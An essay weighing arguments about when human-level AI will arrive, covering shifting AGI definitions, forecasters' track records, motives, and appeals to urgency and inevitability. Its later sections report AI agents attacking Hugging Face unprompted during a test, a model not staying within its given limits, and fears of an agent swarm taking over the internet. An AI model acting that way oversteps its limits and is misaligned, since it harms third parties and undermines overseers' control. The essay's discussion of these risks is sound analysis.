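In 2023, according to Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026), Huang defined AGI as software that could pass tests of roughly normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and he expected it within five years. He was answering the same question in 2023 and 2026, when AGI would come, so he changed his standard when he accepted Fridman's standard of a billion-dollar company. He then weakened the new standard by adding that the company needn't last. He would have had a better case under his old definition, since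 by 2026 models did well on many tests designed for people. His claim fails the fairness test because he abandoned that definition, but this doesn't show that the claim would have been false under it.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI despite its near-perfect score. To some this looked like a retreat. In the spring, Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* had presented the same test as a way to show that AI was not yet as smart as people. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, OpenAI "declared the AGI era" based on that score.

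ARC Prize does well on all three questions. When it launched the test, it said that a top score would not prove AGI, and the same organisation kept to this for the same purpose. It is also consistent to treat failure as decisive and success as inconclusive, just as failing an eyesight test is enough to keep someone off the road but passing it doesn't prove that they can drive.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI models, and it openly admitted that Astra had proved it wrong. It also wrote that a future AGI should solve the games with the standard harness, where Astra had scored much lower. ARC Prize stated that condition alongside the result, so it deserves less weight than the statement made at launch. Because ARC Prize plans a harder test whenever models master the last one, it has yet to say what result would persuade it that AGI had arrived.

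### How a new definition changes the date

If machines could do 80 of 100 cognitive tasks and learned five more each year, the date of AGI would depend on how many tasks the definition required. AGI would already be here if it meant doing most of the tasks, three years away if it meant "almost all" (say, 95), and four years away if it meant all 100. If the last five tasks needed a method nobody has invented, the date for "almost all" would stay the same, but the date for all 100 might be decades later.

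Real forecasts shift in the same way. In one interview in March 2026, Huang first answered "now" and later said there was no chance at all, because he was by then talking about a different kind of company.

| Standard | Who applied it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passing tests at about a normal human level | Huang, 2023 | Within five years |
| Creating a billion-dollar company, even briefly | Huang, March 2026 | Now |
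| Building a company like Nvidia | Huang, March 2026 | No chance with those agents |
| Doing almost all human cognitive tasks | Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Already here |
| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do | ARC Prize, September 2026 | Not claimed for Astra |

Two people whose predicted dates for human-level AI are ten years apart may expect the same machines in the same years and disagree only about which of those machines count as human-level. To find out, one can ask both when a machine will do a specific task, such as run a shop for a year without help. If their answers agree, the ten-year gap comes from their different definitions of human-level intelligence.

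Prediction markets also face the problem of deciding what counts as human-level intelligence. In July 2026, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year at 11 per cent, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI could make or withhold that announcement without changing any of its models.

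## Credibility from past predictions, expertise and motive

People who agree on what human-level AI means can still predict very different dates for it. A listener who can't check their technical arguments may instead judge which speaker is more credible. Speakers encourage this when they say that they were right before, that they know the field, or that an opponent has something to gain.

Remarks about a speaker's past predictions, expertise and motives can be relevant to whether human-level AI is near, even though they are about people rather than machines. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes will fail within a month. It matters whether his earlier warnings came true, whether he knows her kind of car, and whether he earns money by replacing brakes. But these facts don't change the condition of the brakes, and she hardly needs them if she can measure the pads herself.

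| Appeal | Good evidence when | Poor evidence when |
|---|---|---|
| "I was right before" | The earlier predictions were precise, hard to guess and about similar questions, and the speaker counts the misses too | The speaker shows only the successes, or the earlier questions were easier |
| "I know this field" | People in the field have made many such judgements and found out how they did | Nobody has had the chance to learn from mistakes |
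| "They have something to gain" | We have to take their word for something, such as unpublished results | They have given reasons that others can check |

A correct prediction is weaker evidence of skill when the speaker leaves out the misses. Suppose a skilled forecaster has a 40 per cent chance of naming the right year for some event, and a guesser has a 10 per cent chance. One correct prediction then multiplies the odds that the speaker is skilled by four (40/10). But if the speaker made ten such predictions and mentions only one that came true, a guesser would have had a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a skilled forecaster would almost certainly have had one. The odds then rise by a factor of only about 1.5.

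### Simon and Newell's ten years

The most famous failed forecast in AI came from two people with excellent credentials. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had helped to write one of the first programs that found proofs of mathematical theorems. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on behalf of them both, which they published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes its four predictions. Within ten years, a computer would:

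- be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
- write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value

The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them.

The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. No computer had found an important new theorem by 1967 either. The other two predictions are harder to grade. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing music, and a judge whom Simon considered competent had told him the result was interesting, but it was unclear how many critics had to agree for the music prediction to count as true.

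Simon acknowledged how little evidence he had, warning his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". He and Newell knew better than almost anyone what those programs could do, but the prediction also depended on how much a program would still need to learn, which nobody knew. Expertise in chess may have been more useful for judging the chess forecast than expertise in computers. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes someone who had read about Simon and Newell's chess program and laughed at the forecast, "because I knew too much about chess".

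### What a chess forecast can support

Kurzweil did much better on chess. In a book he wrote in the mid-1980s, he predicted that a computer would defeat the world champion by 1998, and he was right with a year to spare. In his review for The New York Review of Books, Searle noted that citing such successes was one of Kurzweil's "rhetorical strategies". Kurzweil wanted readers to regard his prediction of artificial brains as "just more of the same sort of solidly based prediction", in Searle's words. The argument runs:

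1. Kurzweil correctly predicted when a computer would beat the chess champion.
2. He did so by following trends in computing.
3. His forecasts about artificial brains rest on the same kind of trend.
4. Therefore those forecasts are probably right too.

The first premise is true, and the success was not trivial, since Simon and Newell's own chess forecast had been wrong by three decades. The third premise is weaker. When Kurzweil made his chess forecast, programs already played chess, faster machines played better, and everyone agreed on what counted as winning. In 1999, an artificial brain had no working early version and no agreed test. The chess forecast is therefore good evidence that Kurzweil could predict the next stage of a technology that was already improving, but much weaker evidence that he could predict inventions nobody had started to build.

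### Grading Kurzweil's predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* made 147 predictions for 2009, by Kurzweil's own count. He graded them himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), judging 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a few years, because the book had made its predictions by decade.

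In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, arranged an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions. He divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded in random order as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. To be lenient about dates, they accepted anything that had come true by 2011. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, and together the nine gave 531 verdicts. A separate group graded predictions through Youtopia, a website for volunteers, but not in random order.

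In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. This time 34 people graded 105 statements, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported the results. The table combines the stronger and weaker verdicts on each side.

| Graders | Year predicted | True or mostly true | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
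| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously the predictions are read. Two of Kurzweil's predictions, taken in their ordinary sense, would have misled someone planning a business around them. He predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and counted this as true because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He also predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use, and rejected a critic's verdict of "false" while admitting that they were "not yet commonly used in all chips".

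Kurzweil fairly complained that one critic had listed three of his correct predictions and five false ones, ignoring nearly all the others. A commenter on Armstrong's post suspected the volunteers of "defensive pessimism", or expecting little to avoid disappointment or looking foolish. The volunteers may also have been unaware of technology that already existed. But nobody showed that either problem was large enough to explain the gap between Kurzweil's score of 86 per cent for his own predictions and the volunteers' 42.

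Even an undisputed score would be hard to interpret. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. The volunteers graded these separately, and one who marked the first false and the second true wondered whether the second deserved any credit. Other predictions depend on each other. If ten of them assume that computers will keep getting cheaper, they will tend to succeed or fail together, so ten successes are weaker evidence than they seem. We would also need to know how other people's predictions from 1999 fared before calling 42 per cent good or bad. Armstrong still thought the score was impressive, given how specific many of the predictions were, but thought Kurzweil had done poorly at assessing his own accuracy.

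Kurzweil's accuracy varied by subject. He did badly on virtual reality, and the 34 volunteers unanimously rejected his prediction of a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. One commenter thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better with software, such as speech recognition and translation. The software predictions are more relevant to human-level AI, so an overall score may understate his reliability on this question.

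Some readers have suggested that Kurzweil was right about what would happen but about ten years early. Others thought that everything was taking twice as long as he had said. He predicted that computers would pass Turing's test in 2029, which the first correction changes to 2039 and the second to 2059. Chatbots already converse very well in 2026, so 2059 looks much too late, at least for an ordinary version of the test. The usual size of a forecaster's errors about gadgets is a poor guide to how far off he will be about when machines can converse.

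Others repeated Kurzweil's own figure without mentioning that it was disputed. Luu's *futurist predictions* quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis citing the 115 correct predictions as a fact. Diamandis and Kurzweil had co-founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on fast-advancing technologies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. Diamandis therefore had a reason to prefer the higher score, which is why readers might look for an independent one.

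### Ninety-five forecasts of human-level AI

To judge how well people in general predict human-level AI, we need more than one forecaster's record. In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the middle of any range. More than a third of the dates were about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. That is soon enough to sound important, but the forecaster's career may be over before anyone can check. Fifteen of the dates had already passed without human-level AI, and those predictions showed much the same pattern.

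Armstrong and Sotala found little support for another cynical theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those gave a date within five years of the expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding rested on a misread spreadsheet. No column recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the column for how each person arrived at their predicted date, and read the entry "expert authority" as "expert". An AI researcher who relied on intuition therefore counted as an expert, but one who gave reasons did not. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong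 and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then sorted an edited version of the data by occupation:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI after more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Predictions seemed to differ by occupation, though the groups were small. AGI researchers may expect human-level AI sooner because they know more, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought it would succeed soon. The figures can't distinguish these explanations, since they show what each group predicted and not whether it was right.

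The collection also contains only what people chose to publish, and someone who expects no human-level AI for a century has little reason to write about it. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed computer scientists in the early 1970s, most thought human-level AI was more than forty years away. The famous bold predictions of that period were not typical of the field.

### Knowing AI and knowing dates

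Expertise helps most when people see the results of their judgements. A doctor who sees hundreds of rashes learns which ones clear up by themselves. The psychologist James Shanteau found that experts tend to do well on tasks that repeat, break down into parts and give feedback, but badly on unique events without feedback. The first arrival of human-level AI is a unique event, so nobody can have practised predicting it.

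AI researchers are still worth listening to on what current systems can do, why a method fails and what their colleagues will try next, but they need other knowledge to predict what happens outside the laboratory. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who knew far more about neural networks than about hospitals, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would read scans better within five years. AI did become good at reading many scans, but ten years later hospitals still employ radiologists, who also do much other work.

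A speaker can earn more trust by also making smaller predictions that can be checked before the large one. On 1 January 2018, Brooks published predictions about AI, self-driving cars and space travel, with dates running to 2050. He began grading them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) and promised to do so every year. Both Brooks and his readers can use the scorecard to learn, long before 2050, whether he is too cautious.

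### Dreyfus loses at chess

Sceptics also have track records. Hubert Dreyfus, who compared AI research to alchemy in 1965, emphasised how badly computers played chess. A magazine passage from about 1966, which Afflictor reprinted as *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*, made the same point. It reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a well-known program in 35 moves, and added that Simon's "projected world championship is only a year off".

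In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and lost. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack*, the program was the first to enter human tournaments and receive a chess rating. Seymour Papert, a mathematician in the same AI project, enjoyed the result. His *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) has consecutive sections headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" and "Nor Can Dreyfus".

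What the game refuted depends on what Dreyfus had claimed, and people have disagreed about that ever since. There are at least three versions:

- No program yet played even decent amateur chess.
- Programs were close to the limit of what they could achieve.
- No computer would ever play well.

The first version of Dreyfus's claim described the state of the art, and Mac Hack made it out of date. Papert complained that it was already unfair, because the child's victory dated from 1960 and the program still had errors in it. The second version is close to what Dreyfus wrote in 1965, when he suggested that "the boundary may be near". Later programs proved this wrong for chess, which a single win against a philosopher could not do. Retellings often give the third version. *A bit more re John McCarthy*, a message sent to a mailing list in 2026, says that Dreyfus publicly declared what no computer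 could "ever" do. Dreyfus later denied having claimed that such achievements were impossible. The third version makes a better story because his loss at chess then seems to refute his whole argument.

Hubert Dreyfus was not wrong on every point. Simon and Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but when that period ended in 1967, the champion was still human. Anyone judging by track records that year would have had to mark down both sides, for different mistakes.

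Papert's stronger objections were about Dreyfus's reasoning, and they would be just as good if Dreyfus had won his chess game. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus kept asking whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a computer of a given size could play. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all possible computers from the tiny machines of the first decade. Papert also accused him of collecting technical problems that Simon and Newell had reported in particular programs and declaring that no program could overcome them.

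By the 1990s Dreyfus was claiming victory. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) called his book "a view of a bygone period of history" because the attempt to build general intelligence out of facts and rules had failed. He added that this failure did not prove this kind of AI impossible. In 2007 he was less cautious, saying, "I figure I won and it's over—they've given up."

Dreyfus was right about rule-based AI, and he identified the difficulty of common sense early, as an outsider whom most AI researchers dismissed. Language models, however, are neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from rules written by programmers. In 1992 Dreyfus had welcomed such networks as a rival to rule-based AI. People now cite him as having foreseen the problems of today's AI. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* compares this revival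 to a conspiracy theory in which "the truth was there all along". Being right about one method is weak evidence that he would be right about a different one. His arguments may still apply to language models, but people who cite him need to show how.

### Forecasters who expected too little

More recently, careful forecasters have underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting other subjects, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts put the chance at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. Models from two companies reached that level in July 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

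This is better evidence than an anecdote about one philosopher, because the forecasters gave probabilities in advance and the institute published the misses. The superforecasters' good records did not carry over to AI, where the experts did a little better. But one unlikely event does not prove a forecast wrong, since things with an 8 per cent chance happen about one time in twelve. The forecasts start to look bad when many of them miss in the same direction.

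The institute's expert panel also gave 2050 as its median date for AGI, under a demanding definition that required outperforming most professionals at nearly all non-physical jobs. Because the experts have been too cautious about benchmarks, a reader may want to assume an earlier date. How much earlier depends on whether the experts have been equally cautious about jobs, which the benchmark results don't show.

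### "They were wrong before"

The commonest use of track records is against the other side. AGIRecord, a website at an address that begins "boyswhocriedai", lists failed AI forecasts, including Simon and Newell's. The argument is:

1. People have often predicted that human-level AI was near, and so far they have been wrong.
2. Therefore the people who predict it now are wrong too.

Many dated predictions of human-level AI have failed, which gives us some reason to doubt new ones. If forecasters in 1957 felt as sure as forecasters do now, their confidence is weak evidence. But the failures don't show that the new predictions are wrong, because anything that takes longer than people hoped will have a history of failed predictions by the time it happens. In April 1997, every past deadline for a computer chess champion had been missed, and Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in May.

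We can't work out how often forecasters succeed from a list of failed predictions alone. We would also need the successful predictions, the ones whose dates have not arrived, and the predictions of people who expected nothing to happen.

Proponents, who like to list the things that sceptics said computers would never do, can make the same mistake. In 1968 the Scottish chess master David Levy bet several AI researchers that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, and a program beat him in 1989. The defeat did not show that he had been foolish to bet, just as winning the bet had not shown that he would remain unbeaten by a program for another ten years.

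Failed predictions are useful when we know why they failed. Simon and Newell assumed that the step from simple problems to hard ones would be short. We can ask whether a current forecast relies on the same assumption, and what evidence supports it that Simon and Newell lacked. Conversable Economist is about right that over-optimism in 1957 does not prove that similar optimism now is unfounded, but does suggest that experts can get too excited to see the difficulties.

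### How *AI 2027* changed its dates

*AI 2027* put a year in its title, which made its forecast unusually easy to check. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was already 2028, meaning that he thought it as likely to arrive after 2028 as before. The scenario described something closer to the single most likely course of events. The median can be later than the most likely year because AGI expected in two years might arrive decades late but can't arrive decades early. The possibility of long delays moves the median later without changing the most likely year.

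By November 2025, the *AI 2027* authors' median forecasts ranged from 2030 to 2035. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that the forecast should change its name if its authors now expected 2030. Supporters replied that good forecasters change their minds as evidence comes in, and that 2030 was still alarmingly soon.

In February 2026 the authors graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. They estimated that, on the measures they could quantify, progress had been roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, a milestone predicted to take two years would take about three (2 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 3.1). In April they moved their dates earlier again, partly because time horizons now appeared, from METR's measurements, to be doubling about every four months.

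Krishnan had a reasonable point about the title, since many readers would remember the year and never see the qualification. But the revisions don't show that the forecast was worthless, because a prediction that runs about 50 per cent too fast may still be closer to what happened than one that expected progress to stop. The new dates may also be unreliable. Dates that move later in one season and earlier in the next depend heavily on the latest measurements, so each is best read as the middle of a wide range.

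Mocking people who revise their forecasts can also encourage forecasters to be vague, if public corrections damage their reputations more than vagueness does. Kokotajlo and his colleagues could have avoided the criticism by saying only that AGI was "coming soon", as many people do.

### What a motive can show

When a track record doesn't settle the matter, people often argue about motives instead. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, describe AGI as a vague term that helps technology companies attract billions in investment and public spending while avoiding accountability. They cite Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, who said at the White House launch of Stargate, a huge data-centre project, that AGI was coming "very, very soon". They also cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

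There is good evidence that some people profit from saying that AGI is near, but it doesn't follow that AGI is distant. If a company would announce that AGI was near whether or not it was true, its announcement shouldn't change what we believe. Many people treat such an announcement as a reason to believe that AGI is distant, which would make sense only if the company were more likely to make it when it was false.

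A motive also matters less the more we can check the claim. A company's interest in a high score is a serious problem when it reports a score on a secret test, but hardly matters when an independent group runs the test. We may still ask who chose the test.

Some accusations of motive lack evidence. In the blog post *The AGI Inquisition*, Monroe (2026) describes online attacks on several prominent critics of AI and says that these are partly "surely orchestrated by corporates". Monroe directs readers to the critics' own accounts for examples of the abuse, but gives no evidence that companies organised it.

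A statement is more convincing when the speaker expects to lose money by making it. Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024, and when he left he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. Neither decision is easy to explain as an attempt to raise the value of a company's shares.

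The companies have also done things that looked bad for business. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A cynic could reply that a pause advertises how powerful the product is. This is possible, but a theory that counts both launching and withholding a model as marketing can't predict which one a company will do.

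These examples count against the claim that talk of powerful AI is *only* a sales technique, but they are weaker evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Employees who give up money show that they are sincere, but they can still be mistaken. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. That is a reason to worry about control, but a model can be hard to control without being human-level.

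People also accuse sceptics of self-interest. In 1968 Papert called it "cowardice" to fill humanities departments with philosophers who promised that computers would never encroach on what they regarded as uniquely human, implying that these philosophers owed their jobs to the fear of machines. Today, a professor whose career rests on the limits of neural networks might be slow to notice when the networks overcome them. Hanna and Bender, who say that AGI is a myth, recommend their own book, *The AI Con*, at the end of their article.

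Scepticism isn't an obvious way to make money during a boom. According to Constructing Modern Knowledge, Dreyfus "paid a professional price" for his criticisms. Brooks has founded several robotics companies and so might have gained from excitement about intelligent machines, yet he has spent years telling people to expect less. A clever critic could invent a motive for him too, such as a wish to protect customers from disappointment, but the same could be done for anybody, so naming a possible motive proves little. Papert also wrote that he was concerned with the quality of Dreyfus's arguments, not his conclusions, and most of his paper keeps to that.

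### Criticism that spreads hype

Critics can also help to sell a technology without meaning to. In 2021 the American historian of technology Lee Vinsel named this "criti-hype", meaning criticism that depends on hype and feeds it. The critic accepts a company's claim that its product will transform the world, and objects only that the transformation will be terrible. This frightens readers but also convinces them that the product works.

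Suppose a firm advertises that its software can read a job applicant's character from a short video. One critic writes that employers will soon be able to see into our souls. Another asks for evidence that the software predicts job performance. Both are hostile, but the first accepts the firm's main claim and repeats it to a new audience.

An article can also take a date for granted. One that begins "With human-level AI only three years away, who will protect our jobs?" puts the forecast where readers are least likely to question it. They may argue about who will protect jobs while accepting the three-year forecast without examining it. In the terms of *The New Rhetoric*, the writer has turned a disputed claim into a starting point that the audience already grants. Even a writer who is sceptical about dates might do this by accident, because the question about jobs is more interesting to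 write about.

Vinsel warns about unsupported premises, so a frightening conclusion alone does not make a warning "criti-hype". The term fits critics who take the seller's word for what a machine can do instead of checking. *AI 2027* is alarming, but its authors argue at length for their dates and publish what they got wrong, so readers can dispute the premise directly. Calling every serious warning "criti-hype" would be another way of responding to the person instead of the claim.

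## Urgency, inevitability and the burden of proof

People who forecast that human-level AI is close usually want others to invest, pass a law or stop work before it arrives. This deadline applies the same pressure as a "Sale ends Sunday" sign in a shop, which discourages customers from going home to think about the price, even though the price may well be good.

### The decisive moment

Ancient Greek teachers of rhetoric called the right moment to speak or act *kairos*. In 1994 the rhetoric scholar Carolyn Miller argued that kairos helps explain why talk about technology is persuasive, especially forecasting, where the picture of the future depends on how the speaker describes the present. Her main example was the Fifth Generation project, Japan's attempt in the 1980s to build computers that could reason. She found themes of both opportunity and threat in it. Two Americans presented the project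 as a "challenge to the world" in a 1983 book, but in December 1988 New Scientist ran an article headed "Japan's Fifth-Generation Failure".

Scholars disagree about whether speakers find urgent moments or create them. Lloyd Bitzer argued in 1968 that a situation calls for a particular response, and Richard Vatz replied in 1973 that speakers create the situation by choosing what to stress. Some deadlines do exist before anyone mentions them, as when a surgeon says that an appendix is about to burst, and speakers create others, as when a shopkeeper announces that a sale ends on Sunday.

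Applied to AI, the argument usually runs:

1. Human-level AI will arrive soon.
2. What people do before then will largely decide how it turns out, and they may not get a second chance.
3. Doing X now would help more than waiting.
4. Therefore people should do X now.

Speakers tend to spend most of their effort on the first two premises, which fit almost any X. Masayoshi Son used the claim that AI is near to celebrate a huge investment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has used it to support several demands. According to Semafor, he wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be two years away and that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully to avoid catastrophe. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him arguing against helping China's AI industry "during this critical period". In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the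 talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Each demand needs its own version of premise 3, and evidence that AI is near doesn't establish it.

People who hope for AGI and people who dread it often start from the same forecast. Hanna and Bender contrast Ray Kurzweil, who expects limitless abundance, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that a superintelligence will wipe people out. Sometimes someone in one group has taken the date from someone in the other, so their agreement that AGI is near can look like independent confirmation when it isn't.

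### Bill Joy's alarm

That is roughly what happened to Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with Kurzweil and Searle in a hotel bar. He had thought sentient robots belonged in science fiction, but now someone he respected was calling them "a near-term possibility". Searle objected that robots couldn't be conscious, but the conversation still haunted Joy. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, which described a utopia. After reading it, Joy felt sure Kurzweil was understating the danger.

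Joy himself mainly supported premise 2. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines could copy themselves, so one mistake could spread beyond anyone's control. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but for the new technologies "knowledge alone" would be enough. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up the most dangerous lines of research.

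*Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, a reply published in May 2000, called Joy's thoughts on relinquishment "unrealistic". Joy's own reasoning partly supports that complaint. He feared that knowledge alone would be enough to build something catastrophic, but if that is true, a ban works only if nearly everyone obeys it.

Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, disputed the urgency. Hillis thought the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy worried about this gradual change because a series of small, sensible advances could add up to great danger. If he was right, no single step will look like the moment to stop. That is a good reason to agree on a stopping point in advance, but it doesn't establish where that point should be.

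### Amodei's call to slow down

Joy asked researchers to give something up, whereas Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked them to go more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of more AI since about the summer, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators working inside them access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step and said that pacing did not mean halting. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include risk assessments,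 audits and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

In the September essay, Amodei also worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A swarm could do that without matching people at most intellectual tasks, so this part of his case doesn't require AGI to be near. He also wrote that this "could" happen, a qualification that is easy to drop when repeating the claim. If no takeover happens within the year, readers won't know whether the danger was exaggerated or the precautions worked.

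Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reject the description of the July attack as AI going "rogue". They say that OpenAI trained its models to be persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with too little supervision. In their view, the models had no intentions and OpenAI is responsible. This is a useful correction about blame, but a more capable swarm could still do harm without intentions. If negligence caused the attack, supervision and legal liability might do more good than a general slowdown.

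Amodei also had to explain his timing. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That is plausible for laboratory research, but he also wants the extra time for public deliberation. If political institutions move slowly, they would have benefited from starting in 2023.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

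Anyone who proposes to slow down or stop has to answer the claim that somebody will build human-level AI anyway. Hanna and Bender complain that executives and investors describe AGI as an "inevitable and ultimate goal". The argument from inevitability runs:

1. Several rivals can build human-level AI, or soon will be able to.
2. If we hold back, one of them will build it.
3. It would be worse in their hands than in ours.
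4. Therefore we should build it first.

Amodei comes close to arguing from inevitability when he writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". But his case also rests on his belief that AI can be built safely, and he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise.

The second premise can become true because people believe it. Suppose two shopkeepers would both rather close on Sundays, but each opens because the other will. Both predictions are correct, but both would fail if the shopkeepers agreed to close. The blogger thezvi raises this objection to Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that its race to superintelligence leads others to race too. Amodei accepts that leading the field also accelerates it, but answers that other companies copy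 Anthropic's safety practices, partly because job candidates who turn those companies down tell them why. The two writers disagree about which effect is larger, and neither offers a measurement.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. He also asks why an industry with so much money at stake should set its own pace. His argument holds for companies under one government, but a country's laws don't bind a rival state.

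International restraint isn't hopeless. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The scarcity of nuclear material helped, and Joy expected no similar constraint on the new technologies. So far, though, the most advanced AI does face one, because it needs scarce chips and enormous data centres.

According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei wrote in January that China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity. If so, the United States could delay by the "extra year or two" he hopes for without necessarily losing its lead to China. The inevitability argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent halt by one country than against a short slowdown.

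But Amodei's wording may make the international step harder. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's Global Times saw the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI, while President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei's appeal to the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states may reassure American readers, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust the plan.

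A forecast can also turn out wrong because people respond to it. In a debate recorded in Shapira's *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?* (2026), a challenger suggested that warnings would bring people to their senses, so dangerous AI would not come soon. Shapira replied that "humanity is generally insane". Anyone who gives a date has to assume something about how people will respond, and stating that assumption makes the forecast clearer.

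### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial the prosecution has the burden of proof, so the defendant wins if neither side proves anything. In the dispute over AGI, each side wants the other to have that burden.

Sceptics often appeal to the rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. When the odds against a claim are 1,000 to 1, evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false only makes the odds even. The rule is sound, but applying it requires first deciding which claim is extraordinary.

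Hattiangadi and colleagues place the burden of proof on the claim that companies will soon achieve AGI, an expectation they call "baseless". They argue that AI progress needs many kinds of improvement, any of which could hold it up, and that nobody has a precise plan for reaching AGI. They also ask why we should think that the machines people build will know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves if people don't know how to do this.

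The point about bottlenecks is a good reason to doubt a confident date. The rhetorical question is weaker, because engineers often get results by trial and error before they can explain them. Hattiangadi and colleagues also call the claim "highly uncertain" and then conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of doom must be "vanishingly slim", but uncertainty about a claim doesn't make its probability small.

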